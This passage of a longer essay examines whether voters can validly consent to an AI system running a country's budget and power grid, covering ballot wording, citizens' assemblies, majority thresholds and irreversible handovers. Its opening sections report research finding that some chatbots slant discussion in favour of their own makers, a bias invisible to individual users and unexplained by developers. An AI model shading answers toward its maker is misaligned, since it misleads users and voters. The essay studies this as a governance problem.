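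In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect the companies that make them. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 news stories damaging to one of those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own makers than on the others, but the researchers found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, xAI's models had a bias of 0.15.

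Even a bias this small could matter, because it could reach millions of voters, none of whom could detect it from their own conversation. People can compare two newspapers, but a chatbot answers each person in private. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that a user who gets a balanced answer can't know that somebody else got a partisan one.

If the company's chatbot leaves out an important fact about the company's planning system, the omission comes from the party receiving consent. It may not count as withholding in Millum and Bromwich's sense, because people disagree about whether a chatbot knows anything, and the company may be unaware of the bias. On Dougherty's account, the voters' consent could be invalid anyway, because people with a badly slanted picture may not be in a good enough position to consent, whoever is to blame. Voters have reason to consult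 a source independent of the company, just as patients get a second opinion from a different doctor.

People who can't follow the leaflet may need a chatbot to explain it, so banning chatbots from discussing the ballot would be a mistake. Instead, AI companies should have to give independent testers access to their chatbots throughout the campaign. The testers could pose as different kinds of voter, ask each chatbot thousands of questions, and publish what they found. The company that wants the contract should accept a stricter rule, under which its chatbots answer questions about the ballot only from the official text and direct people to both campaigns for anything else.

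### When the developers don't know either

Finke and Casper could detect the bias but not explain it. The companies may have trained it into their models on purpose or by accident, or it may have emerged as a goal that nobody intended. The bias showed up only in large statistical tests. A company in this position couldn't honestly promise that its planning system would never favour the company's own contracts in the budget. Voters wouldn't notice a slight bias either, because one budget a year gives them far too few cases to compare. Testers could have the system draft thousands of budgets for imaginary countries and change only the name of the supplier, but this would reveal only the biases they had thought to look for.

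Millum and Bromwich hold that honest ignorance doesn't invalidate consent. The company would have to publish its test results, including the bad ones, and say what it hadn't tested and what it couldn't explain. Voters could then accept the remaining uncertainty, as volunteers in drug trials do.

But this seems to reward a company that avoids learning its system's risks. Millum and Bromwich hold that a researcher who negligently fails to learn about well-known risks does something wrong, but doesn't control the volunteer's decision, because she knows no more than the volunteer does. Dougherty gives a better answer, using the example of officials who dig up hazardous waste. They must take reasonable steps to put passers-by in a good position to decide whether to cross the site. If somebody crosses because they failed to do this, the officials can't defend themselves by pointing to that person's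 choice. A company that asks for authority over a country's electricity surely has a duty to test its system properly, and it can't rely on consent it got by neglecting that duty.

The comparison with drug trials also has limits. A trial ends, and doctors watch the volunteers while it lasts. People can sensibly accept unknown risks for six months that they shouldn't accept permanently. In Dougherty's example, the medic can't get valid consent and has to act in the refugee's best interests, because every option is dangerous and someone has to choose. But a government whose failing grid still works can usually test the AI system for another year and ask voters when it knows more.

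### A better ballot paper

Imagine that the government's draft question for the planning ballot is "Do you approve the modernisation of national planning to secure our country's future?" It doesn't mention AI or say who would decide anything, and a voter who objects has to vote against the country's future. A fairer version would be:

> **Who should make the final decisions about the national budget and the power grid?**
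>
> ☐ **People.** Parliament votes on the budget and engineers control the grid, as they do now.
>
> ☐ **An AI system.** Its budget takes effect without a vote in parliament, and engineers must obey its orders.

The explanatory text could fit on one side of a page. The details about repairs, blackouts and testing here are invented:

> The result of this vote is binding. If most voters choose the AI system, it will take over on 1 January, with no end date. If most voters choose people, the present system will continue. It had eleven major blackouts last year. Parliament has paid for repairs, which engineers expect to take three years. The AI system has controlled a simulated grid for two years and had fewer blackouts than human engineers did on the same simulation. It has never set a real budget. Its developers cannot fully explain its decisions, and their tests may have missed faults, including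 a bias towards the company that built it. That company is paying for the campaign in favour of the AI system. The government says that a rival country already uses a similar system. Independent inspectors have not confirmed this.

Both campaigns should see the text before it is printed and be able to challenge anything false or missing. The commission should then give it to a thousand people from different backgrounds and ask them whether parliament could change the AI system's budget, whether an engineer could refuse an order, and when the arrangement would end. If a quarter of them think parliament could still make changes, the text isn't good enough, even if it plainly says that parliament couldn't.

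The government may complain that such blunt wording would lose it the vote. That complaint has no merit if people turn against the handover because they have learned that it has no end date. But it is fair if the word "obey" puts off voters who would accept "carry out", so the commission should test both versions before printing either.

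## What citizens' assemblies can and cannot supply

A citizens' assembly could give people time to work out what they think of the handover and let them say that the ballot leaves out the option they want. Testing a leaflet on a thousand people would show where they misread it, but would do neither of these things. An assembly's members, chosen by lottery to reflect the population, spend several weekends hearing evidence and arguing before they recommend anything.

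Some supporters hope assemblies can do more than make recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that assemblies supply "collective consent" to the use of people's data, where companies now rely on each person clicking "I agree". If an assembly could consent to a handover in the same way, the country would not need the planning ballot.

### From the invitation to the official reply

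Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. The organisers mailed 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the assembly had 29 members, who each received $500.

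Few people accept such invitations. Barrett and Greene, who write about state and local government, put the best rates abroad at about 15 per cent. British Columbia sent out about 23,000 letters for its 2004 assembly on electoral reform, and about 1,700 people, or 7 per cent, said they were interested. Organisers correct for this with stratified selection. They ask volunteers for their age, sex, education and other traits, then draw a group that matches the census on each.

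But the census doesn't record everything that affects who volunteers. Suppose half the country trusts the government, and 6 per cent of those people accept an invitation but only 2 per cent of everyone else does. Three quarters of the volunteers will trust the government, and matching them to the public by age and sex won't change that. The organisers of the UK's 2020 climate assembly dealt with a similar problem by asking volunteers how worried they were about climate change and matching the group to the public on that too. An assembly on the planning ballot should do the same for opinion of AI and trust in government.

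An assembly's members also have to actually be chosen at random. In 2018 the organisers of Ireland's citizens' assembly found that a recruiter had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts, and they removed all seven.

Even a perfectly random lottery can produce an unrepresentative group when the group is small. If exactly half of Snohomish County would back a proposal after the same three weekends, a random draw of 29 people could easily be anywhere from one third to two thirds in favour. With 99 members, the usual number in Ireland, the range would be about 40 to 60 per cent.

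The next step is evidence, over which the organisers have a great deal of power. Snohomish's speakers included professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town, but no county employees. The county said it kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members were puzzled that they couldn't question the people they were writing rules for.

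On the second weekend the members acted out imaginary scenes. In one, someone phoned the emergency services about a heart attack and got an AI system that couldn't recognise how serious it was. In another, a resident confronted a politician about new data centres. The facilitator wanted people to understand other points of view, and the exercise may have helped. But neither scene that KNKX describes shows AI doing anything useful, and a scene in which a tired human operator made the mistake might have left a different impression. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that political elites can't easily manipulate assemblies through framing, but that is less reassuring about framing by the people who plan the sessions.

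Organisers also decide what the assembly may discuss. Jessica Rhodes, a member, said facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental costs of data centres. The director of the organisation running the event replied, fairly, that the discussion had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators included the proposals in an appendix.

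*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) calls the instruction that defines an assembly's task its remit. The remit can settle the main question before the assembly meets. If the government in the planning ballot asked an assembly how the AI system should set the budget, 99 people could spend five weekends designing excellent safeguards and never discuss whether the system should set it at all. Events can also narrow the remit. One Snohomish member asked "Why are we here" when the group saw a list of AI tools that the county was already using.

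The members voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass. Thirty-five passed. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments got 79 per cent. That was 23 of 29 votes, so one more would have carried it. Its failure is therefore very weak evidence of what the county's residents would think.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organiser's page, lists 40 members. If 40 people began and 29 voted at the end, more than a quarter dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the keenest.

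The official reply comes last. The county council agreed beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them, but it remained free to reject them. A bigger promise can be worse if the government doesn't keep it. President Emmanuel Macron told France's climate convention, 150 people who met in 2019 and 2020, that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. He immediately rejected three of them and weakened others. The members later met again to grade the government's response and gave it 3.3 out of 10.

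### When voters had the last word

Canada and Ireland have both put assemblies' ideas to a referendum.

| Referendum | Proposal | Yes vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | Single transferable vote | 57.7% | Failed, because it needed 60% |
| Ontario, 2007 | Mixed-member proportional system | 36.9% | Failed |
| British Columbia, 2009 | Single transferable vote again | 39.1% | Failed |
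| Ireland, 2018 | Ending the constitutional ban on abortion | 66.4% | Passed |
| Ireland, 2024 | Wider definition of the family | 32.3% | Failed |
| Ireland, 2024 | Replacing a clause about women's duties in the home | 26.1% | Failed |

British Columbia's assembly, made up of 160 members and a chair, spent most of a year studying electoral systems and then voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. The proposal went onto the ballot in May 2005 without the government rewriting it. It won a majority in 77 of the province's 79 districts but fell short of the threshold the government had set for passing it.

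The gap between 95 per cent of the assembly and 58 per cent of the voters is what one would expect if months of study change people's minds. The assembly's near-unanimity did not predict how the public would vote, and it could not replace that vote. In Ontario, assembly members backed their proposal by 94 to 8, but the public rejected it by almost two to one.

The assembly's endorsement itself seems to have helped the proposed voting system in British Columbia in 2005. Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2008), in *Deliberation, Information, and Trust*, surveyed voters during the campaign and found that some supported the system because they had learned about it and liked it. Others knew little about it but supported it because they trusted the assembly, which they knew was made up of ordinary people like themselves. Many voters had heard little about the system or the assembly. A survey can't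 prove that trust caused the votes, since people who already disliked the old system had a reason to think well of an assembly that rejected it.

Any support the endorsement won didn't last. The ballot paper mentioned the assembly in both 2005 and 2009, but support fell by almost 19 points between the two votes. By 2009 the question had changed from a yes or no to a choice between the two systems, both campaigns now had public money, and the assembly had been over for more than four years.

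The second group of voters used the assembly as a cue, much as the nurse in the planning ballot might follow the grid engineers' union. Their votes still count as consent as long as they knew what the proposal was.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies most often cite Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Sixty-four per cent of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, going much further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee then examined their report, the government published a draft law allowing abortion on request up to twelve weeks, and voters removed the ban by about two to one.

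An exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ found that about two thirds of voters knew of the assembly. But about three quarters said they had always known how they would vote, so it can't have changed many minds directly. It may have mattered more to the politicians, who learned that a liberal law was less risky to propose than they had feared. The assembly helped to get a real option onto the ballot, which the voters then approved.

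The 2024 votes went wrong after the assembly stage, when the government changed the wording of the proposals. An assembly on gender equality had recommended replacing the constitution's clause on women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's version said the state would "strive to support" care by family members. Disability campaigners complained that this committed the state to nothing and treated care as the family's problem. In the other vote, the government proposed to extend the family to "durable relationships", a phrase the assembly hadn't used and ministers struggled to define.

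Both proposals lost heavily. The assembly's wording might also have lost, because some voters opposed any change and others said they didn't understand what they were voting on. But the government could no longer claim that the proposals came from the assembly, even though it would never have held the votes without the assembly. If an assembly in the planning country recommended letting the AI system run the grid with engineers able to overrule it, and the government printed "with appropriate human involvement" on the ballot, the leaflet shouldn't mention the assembly's support.

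An assembly can also write for voters directly. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters each studied a ballot measure for several days and wrote a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 one panel opposed a measure for longer mandatory sentences by 21 to 3. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) found in an experiment that reading the panel's page greatly reduced support for the measure. The measure still passed with about 57 per cent of the vote, since the page could inform only the voters who read it.

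### What people have told governments and companies about AI

Taiwan's government used a much larger and faster assembly in 2024, when scammers were using AI-generated videos of famous people in online advertisements. As Tang describes it, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do, then chose 447 people who together matched the population. They met in groups of ten, with AI only as a facilitator, and an idea went forward only if its author could convince the other nine. That July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to check who pays for advertisements. Fraud was already a political emergency, so the assembly may have shaped the law without being the reason for it.

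California used a looser process to ask a broader question. In May 2026 it opened an online questionnaire about AI and work to every resident, and a smaller group was to discuss the results in live forums over the summer. The smaller group would reflect the state's workforce, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part in all. California has about 39 million residents, and the questionnaire's respondents were self-selected.

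The October report found most support for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people may use AI (Newsroom America, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). An executive order tells state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*), so an agency that did nothing could probably say that it had complied.

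Neither exercise asked whether AI should have the final say over anything. Snohomish came closest. At least 80 per cent of its members agreed that humans should always make the county's final decisions, and they wanted an oversight board that included both experts and residents. They didn't oppose all uses of AI. Hillary Moralez, who had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything", came to see its value for translation. The one assembly to consider something like the planning ballot's question therefore rejected a handover, but it had only 29 members from one county.

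AI companies have also consulted the public. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* lists the main efforts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. That model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. In 2022 Meta held online discussions of bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. It then held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views.

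The public's principles had little effect. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from them to train a model it released. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its models, which a small internal team had written with help from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore objects that the millions of people who talk to the model had no part in it.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging such exercises, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars:

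| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a set procedure |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a stated condition is met |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

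They place Meta's forums at level 1 and think Anthropic's exercise arguably reached that level too. California's questionnaire also belongs there. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but nobody designed it to represent the public, so a high level isn't enough by itself.

Lazar and Pascal (2023) explain in *AGI and Democracy* why level 1 is so low. They write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs has already set the agenda and decided which questions are open to the public. A company may ask the public how polite its chatbot should be without ever asking whether it should build the next one. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, they expect that investment to determine the agenda, however the company organises itself.

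A binding decision at level 3 would answer only half of this objection, since the company would still choose the question. Level 4 would answer more of it, because a law that required a vote before grid engineers lost the power to refuse an order could also require an assembly first, even if the grid company did not want one. Ovadya and colleagues give AI decisions in large-scale infrastructure as an example of where society should be involved.

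### Lafont's objection and Landemore's reply

Suppose a representative assembly hears balanced evidence and a large majority of its members support the handover with no end date. Why not treat that as the public's consent?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives the best-known argument against letting a citizens' assembly decide for the public in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). The members resemble the public when they arrive, but by the last weekend they have learned things and changed their minds, which was the purpose of bringing them together. The rest of the public still thinks what it thought before. If the government then acts on the assembly's conclusion, everyone else must accept it without having gone through the reasons and without any control over the members. Lafont calls this blind deference, and argues that people who defer blindly aren't governing themselves.

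Her argument doesn't depend on the assembly being wrong. The members may well have reached the view that everyone would reach after the same five weekends. But only those ninety-nine people have actually agreed. Everyone else's consent is again hypothetical, and it has the same fault as the hypothetical contract Dworkin criticized.

Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that every large society needs representatives of some kind. Most voters can't follow what their legislators do either, and they defer to them for years at a time. A lottery at least gives everyone the same chance of becoming a decision-maker, whereas elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected. She also wants assemblies to be open, so that outsiders can watch, send in proposals and demand a referendum. She thinks the public must first authorise the arrangement by majority vote, because a lottery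 doesn't confer authority by itself.

Lafont can answer that voters can vote legislators out but have no such power over the 99 members of an assembly that disbands in June. On this point, Landemore's openness to referendums helps her case more than the comparison with parliament does, because people outside the assembly aren't deferring blindly if they can overturn its decision.

Landemore may well be right about everyday laws. A country that had voted to let an assembly set its parking rules would have no grounds to complain about the rules. For the planning ballot, her reply still requires a public vote, either on the handover itself or on giving an assembly the power to approve one. The second vote would be a strange one to ask for, because letting 99 strangers give away control of the budget is as serious a decision as giving it away directly, and voters would have less idea of the result.

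The dispute also matters to the case for AI rule, because someone who thinks it's acceptable to obey an assembly whose reasoning they never followed has given up one reason for refusing to obey an AI system. Lafont treats rule by experts and rule by lottery as two versions of the same shortcut. One important difference is that an assembly's members will live under whatever they decide, and any voter could have been one of them.

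Lafont sees a role for assemblies, but thinks they should speak to the public more than to the government, for instance by explaining why people who study a question end up disagreeing with the majority. Oregon's panels did roughly this.

### A global assembly, and a faster substitute

Landemore and Tang want a global assembly mainly because rival companies and countries would need a witness that none of them controls. Members drawn by lottery can't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to rely on inspectors. But they could choose which inspectors to believe and publish what they heard, and nobody could say they worked for the US government, the Chinese government or an AI lab.

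The best way to organise one, in Landemore's view, would be a process lasting several years, in person and in as many countries as possible. She fears there may not be time, so she proposes three tiers:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Within months, several companies' models turn the answers into a draft global constitution.
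2. A slower online deliberation follows, in which people talk to each other in real time with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it.

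The obvious difficulty with the first tier is that the companies' products would collect and summarise the public's views about those same products. Landemore recognises this, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases they were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. She proposes having several models argue so that their disagreements are recorded, but concedes that a handful of laboratories would still control them all.

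She also admits that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them out. That is a good reason to start with an imperfect text, but not to call the text consent, since women hadn't consented to those constitutions and later generations corrected them largely by giving women the vote.

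The third tier is harder to fault, but its scale is daunting. A global assembly on the climate crisis in 2021 had 100 members, about one for every 80 million people. A group that size can get people with very different lives talking to each other, but few people would feel that its members had spoken for them.

Perhaps everybody could take part through AI agents. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which agents start from their users' opinions and deliberate on their behalf. It warns that such delegation can fail in ways that researchers don't yet understand well. That risk might be worth taking to choose a park's opening hours. Using agents for the planning ballot would be absurd, because they would be deciding whether to give authority to an AI system, and a person whose agent voted yes still wouldn't have been asked.

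### Which questions to give an assembly

Citizens' assemblies are much better suited to questions about AI that require weighing values, such as whether factories should lose power before homes when the grid runs short, or how many extra blackouts people would accept to keep engineers in charge. No engineer is an expert on these questions, and people usually improve their answers after a weekend of arguing with others who disagree.

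Specialists should investigate why a substation failed, because the work is urgent and some of the findings could help an attacker if shared widely. A citizens' assembly also couldn't decide what to do in the ten minutes after the failure. But it could set limits on emergency action years earlier, for example that hospitals keep their supply and that any special powers lapse after a week. After an emergency, an assembly could judge whether officials had kept to those limits. It would need a full account of events, which someone other than the officials under review should write.

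In the planning country, then, an assembly should meet before the ballot, and its members could draft the middle option. They would need the authority to reject the whole idea, speakers chosen by both campaigns, and a legal guarantee that their wording would reach the ballot unchanged.

Assembly members could also help improve voters' understanding if organisers asked them the same questions on the first morning and the last afternoon. If a third of them arrived mistakenly believing that parliament could still amend the AI system's budget, the voters' leaflet has to correct that. If learning that nobody could explain the system's decisions changed more minds than anything else, the leaflet should state that fact near the top. Asking members to proofread the leaflet would be less useful, because after forty hours of evidence they would know too much to notice what confuses a newcomer.

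Suppose the members then back the handover by 90 to 9. The government should print both sides' reasons on the leaflet. Voters who trust the assembly may follow its recommendation, as many did in British Columbia, and in doing so they give their own consent. If the voters reject the handover, the government can use the majority's good arguments in its next proposal, but the assembly's vote does not authorize the AI system to run the grid.

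## What a majority may give away for others and for good

If the planning ballot passes by 60 to 40, four voters in ten will live under an AI system they voted against. Even if the wording and the campaign were fair, those voters did not consent, so something other than their consent must explain why the result binds them.

Locke's explanation was that people who join a political community agree to accept the majority's decisions, because a community that needed unanimity could hardly ever act. Hume's objections suggest that most people never agreed to this. Even those who did, such as immigrants who swore an oath, agreed only to let the majority run the community. Members of a chess club can't complain when a majority raises the fees, but they can if it permanently gives a company the clubhouse and control of the rules.

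Majority rule gives everyone an equal say when people disagree about the grid but need one policy for it. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, favours neither option and lets one changed vote break a tie. The losers have good reason to accept a handover that voters can revisit in four years, because their votes counted as much as anyone's and they may win next time. If the handover has no end date, they may never get another vote on it.

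Rights limit what any majority may do. Even a vote of 95 per cent can't entitle the system to save electricity by cutting off an unpopular minority, or to stop that minority from going to court. People disagree about which rights should limit majorities, so rights can't settle every dispute about the ballot. But everybody includes the right to vote, and it would be worth much less if the elected parliament no longer controlled the budget.

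### How large a majority

Suppose the planning country has 10 million registered voters in five regions, and 7 million of them vote. In the capital region, 3 million people vote and 75 per cent say yes. In each of the other four, a million people vote and 45 per cent say yes. Nationwide, 58 per cent of voters say yes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| More yes votes than no votes | Passes |
| 60 per cent of votes | Fails by two points |
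| Half of all registered voters | Fails, with 40.5 per cent |
| A majority of votes and of regions | Fails, with one region in five |

Requiring 60 per cent of the vote, as British Columbia did in its 2005 referendum, makes it less likely that a passing mood or bad weather on polling day decides the result. But it also lets 41 per cent of voters keep everyone else in a failing system. The higher threshold is hard to justify if voters could easily undo the handover. It is easier to justify if they couldn't, because then only the supporters could try again after losing.

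Setting the threshold as a share of registered voters is a worse idea. Scotland voted for its own assembly in 1979 by 51.6 per cent to 48.4, but the law required yes votes from 40 per cent of the electorate, and only 33 per cent of them voted yes. Under that rule, staying at home had the same effect as voting no.

A double majority, of voters and of regions, protects places that a national majority could outvote. In 2020 a Swiss proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7 per cent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. The rule is unfair because it gives voters in small cantons far more weight than voters in Zurich. That unfairness may be worth accepting for the grid, since somebody has to lose power first in a shortage, and voters in the capital could otherwise approve a system that always cut off the countryside first.

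Rousseau proposed, as a rule of thumb, that the more serious a decision is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and the more urgent it is, the smaller the majority that will do. By these rules, a bare majority could let the system handle one winter's emergency, while a lasting transfer would need many more votes. Denmark's constitution similarly requires five sixths of the members of parliament or a referendum to approve a transfer of powers to international bodies, and a law must state how far the transfer goes.

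### Who belongs in the vote

On 4 November 2006 a German grid operator switched off a power line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. The shutdown overloaded other lines, and about 15 million households across Europe lost power, some as far away as Spain. If a country lets an AI system run a grid that connects to its neighbours', a mistake by the system could black out people who had no vote on the decision to use it.

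According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses a version of the principle to argue that citizens must be able to deliberate on what data AI systems use, what the systems aim at and how people can get redress. The principle explains why it would be wrong to hold the planning ballot only in the capital.

Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it gives votes to too many people. Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing marriage to the same woman. Her answer will affect all four of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The philosopher Robert Goodin also pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes, so organisers can't identify the affected people beforehand. He concluded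 that the only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most questions means nearly everyone on Earth.

A narrower principle gives a vote to everyone who has to obey the result. Only adult citizens vote in the planning ballot, but this principle would add foreign residents, since their taxes would help fund the AI system and it could cut off their electricity. New Zealand already lets permanent residents vote in national elections after a year in the country. The case for including 16-year-olds is also strong, since they would live under the system longest.

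People across the border wouldn't have to obey the system, but they would still need protection from it. A treaty that either side could enforce, limiting what the system may do to the shared power lines, would protect them better than votes would, because a small neighbour could easily be outvoted. Giving them votes would also let them help decide another country's pensions.

### Whether superintelligence would need everyone's consent

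Treaties between neighbours would not be enough for a technology that could kill people everywhere. The Future of Life Institute complains that tech companies are pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports a stronger view, that developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Rost cites a paper by Anthony Aguirre for this view and gives its subtitle as "ASI without humanity's consent is theft". But Aguirre's paper, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), has a different subtitle and makes a more modest claim. Aguirre calls it "deeply wrong" that nearly all of humanity is shut out of the discussion, and says that those shut out should demand to be let in.

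Häggström (2025) gives the argument in more detail in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver sees a bridge starting to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family should refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström thought that releasing GPT-5 might put the lives of eight billion people at risk, but OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release it, had asked few or none of them.

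In the taxi, one passenger's refusal should be enough. If the same rule applied to all of humanity and one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would effectively prohibit any project that affects many people. But according to Häggström, Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, would not count anything short of a veto as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit decisions on this scale, and asks instead for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know about it.

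This is sensible, but it leaves open whose elections they should be. An American election would represent about 4 per cent of the world's people.

A veto for each major country would be more workable than one for each person. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that would run only under rules approved by several parties. If any party could block a change, development would need the agreement of "all major stakeholders", which the paper presents as possibly good. Another option is to require approval from, say, seven of ten parties, and let a country that disagrees return its own chips to stricter rules. But that country's people would still be exposed to any superintelligence other countries built.

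People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development over a risk of human extinction below 2 per cent. Aaronson is entitled to accept that risk for himself, but not on behalf of someone who would accept far less. Agreeing to one such risk also doesn't mean agreeing to the next. If every new model carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

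A defender of the companies could reply that a ban needs consent too, since someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure has not agreed to wait. That is a serious loss, but going without a possible cure is different from having other people risk your life.

The argument shows that one company or country can't accept a serious risk of extinction on everyone's behalf, but it doesn't give every person a veto, any more than each of us can veto cars. Authorising such a risk seems to require at least broad agreement among governments that have asked their own publics, and even that would be enough only if the risk were very low. Millions of people would still have refused and had no way out, so calling the result humanity's consent would be misleading.

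### Consent that nobody can take back

Four older arguments suggest that the planning ballot's proposal is defective because it has no end date, and that a bigger majority couldn't fix this.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explains why the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells themselves gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the reason for respecting the choice. Mill wrote that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". The same applies to a public that permanently gives away control of its budget. The comparison is loose, because citizens under the AI system could still marry, move house and start a newspaper. It fits better the more the system controls, and a system that runs both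 the budget and the power grid comes close to controlling everything a government does.

Locke argued that nobody can transfer more power than they have. People have no right to destroy themselves or to rule others arbitrarily, so they can't give a government such a right. He also held that a parliament can't pass its law-making power to anyone else, because the people gave it power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". On this view, parliament alone couldn't hand the budget to an AI system. A referendum perhaps could, but only if the people kept the power to remove the system, which Locke thought they always retain.

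Rousseau went further in *The Social Contract* (1762). He says that a people may want today what its ruler wants today, but can't promise to want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow, and that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. This argument would rule out the planning ballot, but it would also rule out ordinary parliaments, which Rousseau disliked for the same reason. He also says that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, and this objection is harder to dismiss.

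In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He thought that after that period their laws bound a new majority by force and not by right, so every constitution and law should expire. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and bribery could prevent a repeal that most people wanted.

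Madison replied that some debts pay for things that later generations enjoy, and that chaos would follow if all laws expired on the same day. Both points are fair, but neither justifies a permanent handover. Later generations who inherit a dam and its loan can pay off the loan, but if they inherit a well-run grid and no say over it, no payment will get them that say back. Madison's worry about chaos is a reason to settle in advance what happens when the authority expires.

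### Plebiscites that gave away power

France and Germany have both held votes in which a large majority gave one man open-ended power.

| | France, December 1851 | Germany, August 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| What voters approved | Keeping Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte in power and letting him write a constitution | Adding the president's powers to those Hitler had as chancellor |
| What had already happened | He had dissolved parliament and arrested opponents | The law was in force and soldiers had sworn an oath to Hitler |
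| Official yes vote | About 92 per cent | About 90 per cent |
| How the regime ended | Defeat by Prussia in 1870 | Defeat in 1945 |

Neither yes vote was valid consent, because large parts of France were under martial law and the Nazis had banned every other party. Even if people had voted freely, they would have had no way to reverse their decision. Bonaparte's constitution made him responsible to the French people and gave him the right to consult them, but they had no right to make him do so. He held another vote a year later, to become emperor, while Hitler's government never asked voters about his powers again.

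A date set in law can help remove a ruler, as it did in Chile. The constitution that General Pinochet's government wrote in 1980 required a plebiscite after eight years on whether the junta's candidate should rule for another eight. In 1988 the opposition had 15 minutes of television a night and ran its own count. Pinochet had expected to win, but he lost by 56 per cent to 44 and left the presidency in 1990, though he stayed head of the army until 1998. The date alone wouldn't have removed him if the other commanders had helped him ignore the result.

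### When the right to withdraw is empty

If the planning ballot included a sentence letting voters take the powers back, they would have a legal right to do so, but they would also need to be able to use that right.

The United Kingdom had a legal right to leave the European Union and used it. But the EU had negotiated Britain's trade deals for more than forty years, so after the 2016 referendum the government had to recruit trade negotiators, and it appointed a former New Zealand ambassador as its chief adviser on trade negotiations. Rebuilding the lost skill was slow and expensive, but trade continued in the meantime. People who had handed a power grid to AI and forgotten how to run it could not take three years to relearn, because the grid has to keep running.

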